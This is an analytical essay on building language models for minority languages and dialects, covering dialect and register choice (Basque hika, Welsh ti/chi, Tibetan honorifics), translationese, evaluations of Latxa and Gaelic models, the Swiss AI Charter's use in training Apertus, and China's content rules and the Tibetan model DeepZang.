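| Voice assistant | 71% | 48% |
| Chatbot | 52% | 34% |

Some respondents said they didn't expect a machine to get their own dialect right. About 65% opposed a standard spelling for it and 59% opposed spellcheckers, partly because they want to write exactly as they speak. A chatbot that answers in dialect can hardly accommodate this, because it has to spell every word in some particular way. If enough people read its answers, its spelling could become the standard without anyone having chosen it.

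The researchers recruited volunteers through social media, mailing lists and dialect societies, and about a third of the respondents were active in preserving their dialect. These activists were generally keener on dialect technology, but leaving them out barely changed how people ranked the tools. The preference for tools that understand dialect over tools that answer in it is therefore probably not due to who took part.

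Speakers of Low German, which has several proposed spellings and official recognition as a language, were more in favour than other respondents of chatbots that answer in it. Swiss respondents were especially keen on assistants that understand dialect (87%), but less interested in a standard spelling than the other German and Austrian respondents. In Switzerland, people speak dialect everywhere and often reserve Standard German for writing, so asking a question aloud in dialect and getting a written answer in Standard German would seem normal.

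The survey therefore supports answering in the standard when users already read and write it without resentment. This is probably true of most Basque users, since nearly all Basque text is in Batua. In the BERnaT experiment, even a model trained only on standard text performed fairly well on dialect sentences. Basque isn't a good guide for the Romansh idioms, because someone who writes in Vallader is using the form they learned at school, and Rumantsch Grischun is not a neutral fallback for them.

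Even where a standard is widely accepted, there are good arguments both for answering in it and for answering in dialect. An answer in the standard can feel like a correction, particularly to older speakers who have heard all their lives that their speech is wrong. But answering in bad dialect may be worse than not using dialect at all, because a learner who trusts the chatbot could pick up words that no speaker has ever used. If people publish its answers, the next model may also learn from them.

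I think a public model should answer in a regional variety only if the variety has a written form that its users accept and native speakers have judged the model's writing in it to be good. Otherwise the model should understand the variety but reply in the standard one, without commenting on the user's spelling. By this test, a chatbot could answer in Sursilvan or Vallader once it writes them as well as the Zurich translator does, but not yet in most German dialects.

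Automatic detection of the user's variety would not be reliable enough. When Model and colleagues tried their classifier on informal notes by Romansh journalists, it recognised only 63% of the Puter texts and often mistook Puter for Rumantsch Grischun, the official variety. Such notes are probably closer to what people type into a chatbot than news articles are. A chatbot that relied on the classifier would answer many Puter speakers in Rumantsch Grischun, so letting users choose their variety in the settings would be safer.

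## Register: how formal the model sounds and to whom it speaks

A model can write the right variety and still get the tone wrong. Suppose someone asks a Basque chatbot about a frozen phone, and the answer is "You have to switch it off." The chatbot has to choose both a variety and a form of address:

| | Polite (*zu*) | Familiar (*hi*), to a man | Familiar (*hi*), to a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Basque | Itzali behar duzu. | Itzali behar duk. | Itzali behar dun. |
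| Western dialect | Amatatu behar dozu. | Amatatu behar dok. | Amatatu behar don. |

The table's rows differ in variety and its columns in register. *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (2026) lists a difference in variety: western Basque speakers say *amatatu* where the standard has *itzali*. Register is a separate matter, since someone from Bizkaia can be polite in dialect and two friends who learned Basque at school can be familiar in the standard.

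The news and official prose used to train most public models uses almost only the forms in the top left of this table, because its writers address strangers or no one. It contains some *duzu* and hardly any *duk*, *dun*, *dok* or *don*.

*LoraxBench* (2025), a set of tests for 20 Indonesian languages, found that every model tested handled casual Javanese better than formal Javanese, probably because people write the casual form more often. The results showed no consistent pattern for Sundanese and Madurese, whose speakers use their formal registers more.

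### Basque: *hika*

In Basque, using the informal *hi* for "you" is called "hika", and using *zu* is called "zuka". Muguruza and Bereziartua report in *Revitalizing Basque informal address form hika* that most speakers now use only zuka. To these speakers, *zu* is the ordinary word for "you" and doesn't sound stiff.

In hika, the verb shows the listener's gender even when the sentence has nothing to do with the listener. "The train has arrived" is *Trena etorri da* in zuka, *Trena etorri duk* to a man and *Trena etorri dun* to a woman. A chatbot that used hika would need to know the user's gender even to say that a train has arrived. Hika also has no form for someone who is neither a man nor a woman.

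The male forms (*toka*) are more common than the female forms (*noka*). In a count of conversations in the town of Azpeitia, young people used toka in 15.1% and noka in 1.7%, according to the Basque magazine Argia. Noka once signalled trust but came to seem rude, according to research by Begoña Echeverria reported by NABO, a federation of Basque clubs in North America. A chatbot could therefore offend a woman by using noka, but if it used toka with everyone, it would address her as a man.

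Some women are reclaiming the form. One woman quoted by Bereziartua and Muguruza describes using hika with other women as "some sort of sisterhood". The two researchers also held six focus groups with 24 people in daily contact with hika, and seven paired interviews. Most participants thought hika was worth reviving, especially among women, and didn't see it as a threat to gender-inclusive language.

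Never using *hika* also has a drawback. In *Language ideologies and practices in (en)gendering the Basque nation*, Echeverria (2003) found that secondary schools in San Sebastián associated authentic identity, naturalness and solidarity with everyday spoken Basque, whose most noticeable sign was the familiar form. People who share this view may find a chatbot that only uses *zu* correct but a little bookish.

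There seems to be no published test of whether models can use hika. Such a test would be easy to write, since a sentence like the one about the train has only one correct verb once the listener is known.

### Welsh: *ti* and *chi*

Welsh speakers use *ti* with one person they know well, and *chi* with a stranger, an older person or a group. Using *ti* with an older stranger can therefore sound disrespectful, and using *chi* with a friend can sound distant. We Learn Welsh's *Using Formal and Informal Welsh*, a guide for learners, recommends *chi* when in doubt. But the guide adds that most Welsh people are relaxed about mistakes, and that speakers now switch to *ti* sooner and less predictably than they used to.

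A polite sentence can also be more or less literary. The polite Welsh for "you are" is *rydych chi* in a professional document or on the news, but *dych chi* in conversation, or *dach chi* in the north. A chatbot that used full literary Welsh for small talk would sound odd, even with the right pronoun.

Bangor University made a table of ten Welsh registers, from archaic to slang, to help computers sort texts for a corpus. "I am" is *yr ydwyf* in archaic Welsh, *rwy* in neutral prose, *dw i* in informal writing and *fi* in slang. *Ti*, the informal singular "you", appears only in the spoken, regional and slang columns, and technical texts seldom address anyone, so a corpus of reports and public websites will contain very little *ti*.

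According to the Welsh Government, Bangor's Iriaith project collected nearly half a million English and Welsh sentences for training and has built a Welsh version of Llama. The dataset's name, Llyw Cymru, suggests that the sentences come from government websites.

No test of models on *ti* and *chi* seems to exist either, but *BanglaSocialBench* (2026) shows how to build one. Each question describes a situation in Bangladesh, including the setting and the people's ages and genders, and the model must give the right form of address, such as the one a tenant would use for the doorman. A Welsh version would have to accept more than one answer in many situations, because usage is changing.

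### Tibetan honorifics

Lhasa Tibetan has honorific nouns and verbs as well as an honorific word for "you". The plain word for "hand" is *lag pa* and the honorific is *phyag*. Speakers use honorific words for the body, belongings and actions of a person they respect, and plain words for their own. Using the plain word for a lama's hand would sound disrespectful, and using the honorific for one's own hand would sound conceited or comical. Amdo speakers use far fewer honorifics, so a model that used them in Amdo Tibetan as often as Lhasa speakers do could sound oddly formal.

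Developers in China have begun to offer a choice of tone. The Zhida input tool, which a state laboratory presented in Xining in September 2026, can polish Tibetan text in formal, friendly and academic styles, according to *China unveils first multilingual, multimodal AI input method for Tibetan language* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The article doesn't mention honorifics, and choosing a style wouldn't be enough to get them right, because a friendly note about a teacher still needs honorific words for the teacher. There are also no public tests of how well models, including DeepZang, handle Tibetan honorifics.

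### How formal are models?

Most recent measurements of formality cover widely spoken languages. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured the formality of models' English answers using features such as word length and the share of Latin-origin words. Answers were most formal in a school setting and least formal for a video blog, and they leaned formal even when the setting was neutral.

Researchers can't simply repeat this in Basque or Welsh, because the number of Latin-derived words is a poor measure of politeness there. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) proposes a method that would be easier to transfer, which compares how often each linguistic feature occurs in human and machine texts of the same register. For Welsh, researchers could count *dych chi*, *rydych chi* and *ti* in a model's chat messages and in real ones, though they would first need someone to collect the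 real messages.

Having another model rate formality is cheaper, but its ratings may be poor in smaller languages. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings with people's. The correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, was 0.77 for English, 0.80 for German, 0.47 for Hebrew and 0.37 for Russian. These figures are rough because the study used only 30 texts per language, and people agreed with each other less in Hebrew (0.62) than in English (0.81). Still, the correlation was lowest for Russian, which has far more text online than Basque, so a model may also fail to detect when Basque is too stiff.

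### Translationese

*Translationese* is the set of traces that a source language leaves in translated text. In Scottish Gaelic, grass is *gorm*, which dictionaries usually translate as "blue". Someone translating word for word from English would write *uaine*, "green", which is grammatical but isn't what Gaelic speakers say. *GaelEval* (Devine, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why translated tests can miss what matters in a language.

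When a project lacks instruction data in its own language, it often machine-translates English requests and answers. An assistant trained on them can pick up translationese, learning to reply by default with the phrasing and layout of the translated answers.

In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) print one of the English answers they translated for Latxa, about primary and secondary market research. It has two definitions, two bulleted lists, four points to consider and a last sentence that recommends combining both methods. The Basque version keeps all of this, but it uses two word orders for "secondary market research". One is *merkatu ikerketa bigarren mailakoa*, although Basque normally puts a phrase like *bigarren mailako* ("second-level") before the noun, as the answer's last sentence does.

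The team's translation prompt asked for Batua, the standard form of Basque, so translated instructions can narrow the range of dialects as well as the style. Translation can even change the task, as when "Translate this sentence to English" became "Translate this sentence to Basque".

Do users notice? Sainz and colleagues trained small models with the English instructions, the Basque translations or both, and Basque speakers compared the answers. The models in this table also trained on ordinary Basque text, and a higher score means that people preferred the model's Basque more often:

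| Starting model | English instructions | Translated instructions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, not instruction-tuned | 1027 | 1002 | 1019 |
| The same, already trained on Basque text | 1026 | 994 | 1021 |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | 1036 | 1034 | 1038 |

For the first two models, instructions translated into Basque led to lower-rated Basque than English instructions did. Either translationese or simple translation mistakes would explain this. The effect is also small, since a 25-point lead means winning about 52% of comparisons under the paper's formula. There was practically no difference when the starting model could already follow instructions. Translated instructions therefore seem to make a model's Basque somewhat worse, but ordinary Basque text and a good starting model can make up for it.

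English still influences a model trained without the translations. The largest Latxa model in the comparison learned to answer from English examples alone, so it may well write natural Basque sentences but arrange them in an English-style answer full of bullet points.

### The Basque public evaluation

These scores come from a public event that Sainz and colleagues call the largest human evaluation for a low-resource language to date. Over 14 days, about 1,680 people gave 12,890 preferences, an average of nearly eight each.

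Participants wrote any request they liked and got answers from two of 21 chatbots. They then chose the better answer, or a tie, once for content and once for the quality of the Basque. If the two choices conflicted, they also gave an overall verdict. The separate question about language was needed because not all the models wrote sound Basque.

| Model | Content | Language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1183 | 1093 |
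| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1150 | 1082 |
| Latxa, 70 billion parameters | 1127 | 1083 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, unadapted | 766 | 783 |

The top three models' language ratings differ only within the margin of error. These judges therefore rated the Basque of a public university centre's model about as highly as that of the best-known commercial models of 2024, though they rated its content lower.

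The event was open to Basque speakers of any proficiency aged 14 or over. Most participants had a university education and high or native proficiency, and such people cast most of the votes. They are good judges of whether formal written Basque is correct and fluent, but they are less likely to notice when an answer is too difficult for a beginner or for an older native speaker who never learned to read Basque at school.

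Prizes probably affected who voted most. The organisers based them on how active users were, which attracted some who voted carelessly to win. The team banned those it identified, but the honest enthusiasts remained, and because they voted often, their views count for more than those of someone who voted once.

Participants reported their education and proficiency, but not their dialect or whether they had learned Basque at home. Researchers could therefore compare groups by education and proficiency, but they can't tell from the votes whether people in Bizkaia, or new speakers, wanted something different.

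Every chatbot received a hidden instruction, the system prompt, that required standard Basque (Batua) and told it to "respond in formal Basque". Participants had no familiar answer to choose, so the result can't be evidence that Basque speakers prefer formality, and more participants wouldn't have changed that. Sainz and colleagues suggest using the published votes for preference alignment, but a model trained on them would learn which formal Batua answers this group prefers.

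The scores also closely followed the models' results on tests originally written in Basque, including official language exams. The team suggests that such tests could stand in for human judges. That would save a lot of work, but official exams reward standard Basque, so dialect speakers' ideas of good language would have even less influence.

### Who counts as a good judge?

Devine and colleagues gave 19 models 120 multiple-choice questions on Gaelic grammar and idiom. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3%, above the 78.1% average of 30 fluent speakers. The best open models, the kind a public project can adapt, scored 45%, compared with 25% for guessing.

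This doesn't mean that Gemini speaks better Gaelic than Gaelic speakers, because the test at least partly measures closeness to the grammar book. An expert wrote the questions with the help of a recent grammar and, where possible, chose wrong answers that people really use, so a speaker could lose a point for a form heard every day. Devine and colleagues removed three questions that seemed to depend on dialect or have several good answers. They note that formal lessons may make people more familiar with the prescriptive forms in the test. Choosing the right form from a list is also easier than writing a natural paragraph.

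Automatic judges have a different weakness, in that they may pick a winner where people see a tie. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Arana, Etxaniz and colleagues, 2025) compared two Basque assistants that answer questions about images. People called 54% of the comparisons a tie, while GPT-5 called only 37% a tie. Either the people were less attentive or GPT-5 found differences that didn't matter to them.

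Public bodies have started to take part in testing. Údarás na Gaeltachta (2026), the Irish state agency for the Irish-speaking districts, worked with two universities and independent researchers to launch a public ranking of models that covers grammar, culture and context as well as translation. In Wales, the Welsh Language Commissioner's *Artificial Intelligence and the Welsh language* (2025) requires AI systems to use Welsh "correctly and naturally" but deliberately does not define the phrase in detail, because its meaning depends on context and on what users expect. It suggests review by competent Welsh speakers, comparison with recognised standards, and user feedback. These checks can conflict, since a reviewer with a style guide may correct a phrase that users found natural.

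### Should a public model be formal by default?

The main argument for a formal default is that it is safe. The user of a council chatbot could be a teenager or a retired judge, and few people will take offence at *chi*. In Basque, using *zu* also avoids having to guess the user's gender. Learners benefit as well, since a polite standard sentence will work almost anywhere, whereas a learner who copies *hika* from a chatbot may use it with the wrong person.

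Register also matters for the status of minority languages, which campaigners worked hard to get into offices and laboratories. The Welsh Language Commissioner sees AI as an opportunity to use Welsh more as a working language, including for writing technical texts in Welsh from the start.

Critics of a formal default reply that it makes the language sound bureaucratic. If a young person can joke with a chatbot in Spanish but gets official-sounding replies in Basque, Spanish becomes the language for everything enjoyable. A formal default may also hurt learners, because some new speakers of Basque already find it hard to chat informally, and a formal chatbot gives them more practice in the formal language they already know. The Commissioner also warns that overly technical or unnatural Welsh creates barriers for everyday users, and asks developers to avoid "unnecessary formality".

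The two sides disagree less than it seems, because language can be polite without being stiff. In Welsh, *dych chi* is both polite and conversational, and a Basque chatbot can use *zu* in short, ordinary sentences without five bullet points. A sensible default would be polite address in plain language, switching to *ti* when a Welsh user uses it first. Hika, the familiar form of address in Basque, is harder because some of its verb forms depend on the user's gender, which the chatbot can't safely infer. Users should be able to turn hika on and choose the form themselves.

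Letting users choose the model's register would fit a wider trend. Platzgummer and colleagues cite the linguist Helen Kelly-Holmes, who argues that the internet has entered a period of mass customisation in language. But many users never open the settings, so the default register will still matter most.

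## Where the model's values come from

A chatbot can answer in faultless Vallader, address the user politely, and still give advice that hardly anyone in the Lower Engadine would give. A model's *values* are the leanings in its answers to questions that facts alone don't settle, such as whether adult children should look after their parents or whether a region may secede. Values enter a model in two main ways. A project that adapts another developer's model inherits some of that model's leanings. A project or a government can also write rules and have developers train the model to follow them.

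### Speaking a language and sharing its speakers' views

Understanding a language doesn't guarantee knowledge of the place where people speak it. Sainz and colleagues gave several models a Basque reading test and a quiz, also in Basque, with one part on world culture and one on Basque culture. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Reading | World culture | Basque culture |
|---|---|---|---|
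| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters, unadapted | 89.1 | 83.5 | 53.5 |
| The same, adapted to Basque (Latxa) | 91.0 | 87.4 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 92.9 | 91.0 | 74.8 |

Llama could already read Basque nearly as well as GPT-4o, but it knew little about Basque culture. Asking the same questions in English hardly raised its score (57.0). Training on Basque text raised the score by 24 points in Basque and by 18 in English, so the model could use what it learned from Basque text when answering in English. Opinions may well carry over between languages in the same way. If so, a model trained mostly on English would mainly carry opinions from English text into its Basque answers.

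Training on instructions translated into Basque did not improve the models' knowledge of the Basque Country. A small Llama model scored 45.0 on the Basque culture questions before any adaptation, 43.0 after training on translated instructions alone, and 66.3 after training on ordinary Basque text alone.

A model can have good local knowledge without sharing local views. It may know when Basques celebrate Aberri Eguna, their national day, and still describe it as a foreign newspaper would. Platzgummer and colleagues cite work by Veselovsky and colleagues (2026) as evidence that models give answers that don't fit the culture of the language they are writing in, which makes the answers less diverse and more stereotyped. The title of that work, *Localized cultural knowledge is conserved and controllable in large language models*, suggests that the models have the local knowledge but don't use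 it unless someone gets them to.

A direct test of values would compare a model's answers with a survey of speakers. Let pₖ be the share of speakers who choose answer k, and qₖ the share of runs in which the model chooses it. A simple measure of agreement is

overlap = Σ min(pₖ, qₖ),

which is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose 60% of Basque speakers agree with some statement, 30% disagree and 10% are unsure, while the model gives these answers in 20%, 50% and 30% of runs. The overlap is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. If Americans split 25, 50 and 25, their overlap with the model is 0.95, and on this question the model speaks Basque but answers like an American.

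Such a test has to allow for disagreement among speakers. A model that always gave the Basque majority's answer would also have an overlap of only 0.6, because it would never give the other two answers. Researchers would also need to ask the questions in Spanish and English to see whether the language changes the answer.

### The Latxa recipe

The instructions for Latxa, the Basque model, came from Llama 3.1, the American model it is based on. Sainz and colleagues wanted to find the best way to turn Llama into a Basque assistant using only material realistically available for a small language. They could start from the plain version of Llama, which only continues text; the plain version after further training on Basque; or the instructed version, which Meta had already trained to answer requests and to avoid harmful or biased replies.

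To generate instructions, the team gave the instruction-tuned Llama the marker that opens a user's turn, with no request after it. The model continued the text with a likely request and then answered it. Five different openings steered it towards general questions, mathematics, arithmetic, programming and translation. The team removed duplicates, unfinished requests and anything Llama itself rated as poor. It produced 4 million English examples this way but used only 1 million, because models trained on all 4 million seemed to give worse answers in a small internal comparison.

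The Basque-trained Llama then translated these examples into standard Basque. The last ingredient was the corpus of the first Latxa models, 4.3 million Basque documents. Each ingredient (corpus, English instructions, Basque instructions) could be included or left out, which gives 8 mixtures for each of the three starting points, or 24 in all. Excluding those that would only have repeated a model's earlier training left 18 configurations: the unadapted instructed Llama and 17 new models with 8 billion parameters each.

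The team had a good scientific reason for taking the instructions from Llama. Examples from a stronger commercial model would have brought in that model's knowledge, and it would have been unclear whether a better result came from the training method or from the examples. But Latxa therefore learned to be an assistant from Llama's answers to Llama's own questions, with no Basque speaker choosing the topics. Real users in the public evaluation probably asked more about local matters, since the models' ranking there closely followed their scores on tests of local knowledge.

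The starting point made a modest difference. With the corpus and both sets of instructions, the small models scored as follows:

| Starting point | Average on 14 Basque tests | Overall score from Basque users |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Llama | 61.2 | 1025 |
| Plain Llama, already trained on Basque | 60.7 | 1022 |
| Instructed Llama | 64.2 | 1050 |
| Instructed Llama, unadapted | 51.8 | 722 |

Starting from the instructed version gave the best results on both measures, and Sainz and colleagues recommend it. Meta had spent far more on training Llama as an assistant than a university centre could, and the method keeps most of the benefit. The English instructions are partly meant to preserve Llama's earlier training. When the team trained the instructed Llama on Basque text without any instructions, its score from users was 942, and adding instructions raised it by about 100 points.

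The same recipe may import Llama's values. Meta trained Llama to follow requests and to prefer better answers, and people working for an American company decided which answers were better. A recipe that preserves the model's helpfulness has no obvious way to exclude what the model learned about, say, when to give both sides of a dispute.

A Basque project that wanted to avoid this could start from plain Llama and lose about 3 points on the tests. Users would hardly notice the 25-point difference in their own ratings. But the project would have to supply its own training against bias and harm, and it would still be copying the same assistant as long as its instructions came from Llama's answers. Llama-eus, another Basque model, went through preference alignment, but with machine-translated data, so the standard for a better answer probably also came from abroad.

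### Bias tests in Basque

Sainz and colleagues tested the models for social bias but did not survey their opinions. They used BBQ, an English set of questions about stereotypes, and a Basque adaptation of it by Zulaika and Saralegi. A question in this style might describe a grandfather and a grandson in a phone shop and ask which of them couldn't use the phone. If the story doesn't say, the right answer is that there is no way to know, and a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. In other questions the story does give the answer, and the model has to choose that answer even when it contradicts the stereotype.

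The models got these percentages right:

| Model | Basque | English |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, adapted from plain Llama | 51.7 | 72.4 |
| 8 billion, adapted from instructed Llama | 70.8 | 87.1 |
| Instructed Llama, 8 billion, unadapted | 71.0 | 87.7 |
| 70 billion, adapted from instructed Llama (Latxa) | 85.3 | 94.4 |
| Instructed Llama, 70 billion, unadapted | 84.9 | 95.3 |

The two adapted small models were trained on the same Basque corpus and the same English instructions, and differed only in their starting point. The one that started from instruction-tuned Llama scored 19 points higher in Basque and 15 higher in English. Better reading comprehension may explain some of this gap, but that model's lead on the reading test was only 7 points in Basque and 5 in English, so most of the gap probably comes from Meta's earlier training.

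Adaptation to Basque, by contrast, changed the bias scores by less than one point in Basque and by at most about one in English, while the small model's average on the other Basque tests rose by about 12 points. It may be that better comprehension raised the bias scores and fading alignment lowered them, so the two effects cancelled out. Either way, the adapted model shows about as much bias in Basque as Llama did.

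This inheritance is useful, since few Basque speakers want a chatbot that assumes old people can't use phones, but it is incomplete. Every model in the table scored 9 to 21 points lower in Basque than in English, so the same model either relies on stereotypes or misreads the story more often when someone writes to it in Basque.

The test can't show whether Latxa shares Basque speakers' values. BBQ draws on stereotypes familiar in the United States, and a high score means only that a model avoids unsupported assumptions about people. A model could get every question right and still discuss Basque self-government or bullfighting the way an American newspaper would. Because Meta's training carried over so well on bias, other leanings probably carried over too, but someone would have to measure them. The results apply only to models built on Llama 3.1, and the version of Latxa that HiTZ presented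 in November 2026 may behave differently.

### The Swiss AI Charter

Swiss developers trained Apertus from scratch, so it had no backbone model from which to inherit values. For questions on which people disagree, they wrote the Swiss AI Charter, drawing on values they associate with the Swiss constitution, such as neutrality, federalism, a preference for consensus, and respect for the country's different languages and cultures. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the charter and the training of the first version of Apertus.

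The charter is a little over two pages long and has 11 articles, each with three to nine clauses. Article 10, on human agency, requires, among other things, that "control and decision-making authority always remain with humans" and that the model show no interest in preserving itself.

To find out whether people agree with the charter, the team surveyed 163 Swiss residents. It recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and through a research laboratory at ETH Zurich. About 88% passed an attention check. Respondents read each article in full and said how far AI chatbots should follow it, on a five-point scale from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not". In the table, the second column counts only people who took a side:

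| Article | "Always/definitely yes" | Agree, leaving out neutral answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Response quality | 75.2% | 99.4% |
| 2. Knowledge and reasoning standards | 87.1% | 99.4% |
| 3. Respectful communication | 70.3% | 95.4% |
| 4. Preventing harm | 91.3% | 98.9% |
| 5. Resolving value conflicts | 67.6% | 97.5% |
| 6. Professional competence boundaries | 61.8% | 92.6% |
| 7. Collective decision-making | 61.0% | 94.9% |
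| 8. Autonomy and personal boundaries | 72.6% | 96.4% |
| 9. Long-term orientation and sustainability | 59.5% | 93.6% |
| 10. Human agency | 70.2% | 96.7% |
| 11. AI identity and limits | 66.1% | 95.8% |

Hernández-Cano and colleagues give the average agreement as 97.3% and conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values. The figures contain two small inconsistencies, neither of which changes the overall result much. The eleven rows average 96.4%, and the full results include shares of 0.5%, which are impossible with 163 people because one person is 0.6%.

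### What does 97% agreement prove?

The survey is good evidence that the charter contains nothing that many Swiss residents would find offensive. A team that skipped it could have missed an article that a third of the population rejects.

This agreement is weak evidence that the values are Swiss. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to be unclear, rude or harmful, and a sample of Basques, Norwegians or Americans would probably have agreed almost as often. The team had no comparison group, so it can't tell whether any article is more popular in Switzerland than elsewhere. None of the articles' titles mentions neutrality, federalism or multilingualism. The article that sounds most Swiss, on collective decision-making, got less emphatic support than nearly all the others.

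A second task in the survey is more informative because respondents had to rank the eleven principles by importance. Knowledge and reasoning came first by a wide margin, and human agency and preventing harm also ranked high. Collective decision-making, long-term orientation and resolving value conflicts ranked relatively low. So these respondents mainly wanted a chatbot that gets its facts right, and cared less about the charter's principles on living together in a divided country.

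Agreement on principles also doesn't settle hard cases. If someone asks Apertus whether schools in the Surselva should teach in Rumantsch Grischun, one answer might stress that a common standard helps Romansh survive, and another that families have a right to the variety they speak. These answers can both be accurate and respectful. Under Article 5, the model should handle trade-offs openly, but that doesn't determine how much weight each consideration should get. A survey that showed people two actual answers and asked which was better would reveal disagreements that the charter's wording hides.

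The main results don't separate Switzerland's language groups, and the sample was too small to do so reliably. A random sample of 163 residents would include about 13 Italian speakers and one Romansh speaker. So the survey can't show whether Romansh speakers want the same things from a chatbot as German speakers do. A useful comparison would need perhaps a few hundred people from each group, and the team would have to recruit Romansh speakers specifically.

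### From the charter to the model

A charter affects a model only if developers use it in training. The Swiss team started with a large collection of prompts that an American research project had assembled for preference alignment. The team used Qwen3-32B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, to separate prompts with a single correct answer regardless of ideology from those whose answers depend on a person's commitments. After adding prompts from two other collections, the team had 380,537 ordinary prompts and 72,698 controversial ones.

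The team used the charter to judge only the controversial prompts, about 16% of the total. For the rest, it used an existing reward model, a program that scores answers for general qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. This reward model was a version of Llama, further trained on 26 million comparisons that people and AI systems had selected together. Most of the alignment of the first Apertus therefore followed an existing standard for good answers.

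Deciding what counts as controversial is a value judgment. The team compared Qwen's sorting with 800 labels by volunteers from ETH Zurich and EPFL, and Qwen matched them 73% of the time. The volunteers were unanimous on only 52% of the items, so people also disagree about which questions are controversial. A question such as "Is Valencian a kind of Catalan?" could easily be classed as factual, in which case the developers would not use the charter to score the answers.

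For each controversial prompt, three Qwen models and two Llama models wrote answers while playing various characters, one of them based on the charter. Apertus itself wrote ten more. Qwen3-32B then acted as the judge. It received the full charter, the question and one answer, with an instruction to rate the answer from 1 to 9 and not to think or explain. The team didn't simply take the number that the judge wrote. It used the probability that the judge gave to each number:

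score = Σ k × p(k), for k from 1 to 9.

If the judge gives a probability of 0.2 to a 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the score is 7.1. This allows finer distinctions than whole numbers would. The judge then ranked the five highest-scoring answers by comparing them in pairs.

In the last step, the team converted the scores into rewards. An answer's reward is the share of Apertus's own ten answers that score no higher. An answer that beats eight of the ten gets 0.8. Training makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward ones less likely, with a penalty that keeps the model from changing too much. The reward depends only on how the judge ranks the answers, not on whether its scores are high or low overall.

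The charter is Swiss, but a Chinese model applied it roughly a million times, once for each answer it rated. Where the charter is vague, the judge model's own leanings can determine the rating. This need not make Apertus sound Chinese, because the judge was given the Swiss text and most disputed questions have nothing to do with China. But on the status of Tibet or Taiwan, a judge from a Chinese company might rate answers differently than a Swiss panel would.

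The team's check on the judge couldn't detect such a preference. The team had Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse step by step, then tested whether the judge could put the versions back in order. This shows that the judge can recognise a spoiled answer, at least when the same model spoiled it, but not that Swiss people would agree with how it ranks two good answers that take different positions. A fairly cheap test would be to give the same charter and answers to judge models from several countries and a panel of Swiss residents, and look for topics where the rankings differ.

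Such a test is possible because the Swiss team has published the charter, the judge's instructions and the training data. Outsiders would usually have to guess at these for a commercial model.

### China's content rules

Chinese law requires generative AI models to uphold "core socialist values" and pass security reviews, according to *Chinese AI Models Face Global Trust Deficit Due to Censorship* (2026), a critical report by the Indian news agency IANS.

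As written, China's core socialist values are about as general as the Swiss charter. The official list has twelve, including harmony, equality, justice and patriotism, and a survey of Chinese residents would probably find high agreement with most of them too. The two differ in who interprets the values and what happens to a developer who interprets them differently. The Swiss AI Charter is not legally binding, and a developer who dislikes it can retrain Apertus without it, but a Chinese company that offers a chatbot to the public has to satisfy the state's reviewers.

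Other laws deal specifically with ethnic minorities. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) discusses a law that had been in force for just over four months in late November 2026. The law makes Mandarin the basic language of instruction in schools and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Article 31 mentions AI by name and includes a duty to delete and report prohibited content. An earlier set of rules has required platforms to police content that "undermines ethnic unity" since 2020.

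Article 15 of the same law promotes the digitalisation of minority languages, so one statute both supports these languages and controls what people say in them. Lopez and Ottinger argue that the two are connected in practice, because a state needs AI that understands a minority language before it can monitor that language automatically. They also expect the state to use AI to produce content it wants people to see.

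Models can fail to meet legal requirements, especially in small languages. The models that Lopez tested still wrote hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian. Lopez also found that the state's progress in collecting minority-language data wasn't reaching the commercial models that people use.

### DeepZang's data and uses

Nearly everything known about how Choknor built DeepZang, the Tibetan model, comes from the company through Chinese state media. According to the state-owned Sixth Tone, the training data includes nearly 70 million pairs of matching Tibetan and Chinese texts, as well as the recorded speech. The company collected data in places including libraries, medical institutions and monasteries.

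Paired text is ideal for translation, which seems to be DeepZang's main use, but it may also shape the content of the model's output. If most pairs started as Chinese documents with Tibetan translations, the model has learned to express in Tibetan what Chinese institutions wrote. It has learned quite different content if many started as Tibetan works from monasteries. The reports don't give the proportions or identify the texts the company left out.

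DeepZang may also be built on an existing model. In China Daily's *DeepZang empowers Xizang public services* (2026), the company's founder, Tenzin Norbu, says that adapting general large models to Tibetan had been a research focus for years. This suggests that Choknor adapted one to make DeepZang, but neither China Daily nor Sixth Tone names a model. If it was a Chinese model that had already passed the state's review, DeepZang could have inherited that model's political answers, much as Latxa inherited Llama's caution about stereotypes.

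The state-media figures are hard to check and aren't always consistent. Sixth Tone reports that the model cut some translation jobs from 40 minutes for two or three people to just over 10 minutes for one, while a translator quoted in China Daily puts the new time at just over 20 minutes. The founder also claims more than 350 million visits and 23 billion tokens, or about 66 tokens a visit. That average would fit looking up a phrase or translating a few sentences better than long conversations.

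Xinhua's *Tibetan large language model DeepZang unveiled in China* (2026) gave the same corpus figures in March that the other outlets gave in October. Choknor may have improved the model in other ways, and Tenzin Norbu describes significant progress with dialects, but the reports contain no test results. Tibetan Review, an exile publication, noted that the founder acknowledged to reporters that the model is currently limited by the scope of its data.

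The intended uses go well beyond translation. Global Times' *China’s first Tibetan-language LLM DeepZang upgraded for applications including grassroots governance* (2026) lists public services, education, health care, tourism and local administration. Some of these uses would plainly help people. China Daily describes doctors from other parts of China using the model to talk to Tibetan herders, and patients benefit from being able to explain their symptoms in Tibetan, however the model presents history. Its treatment of history and politics matters more in schools and local government.

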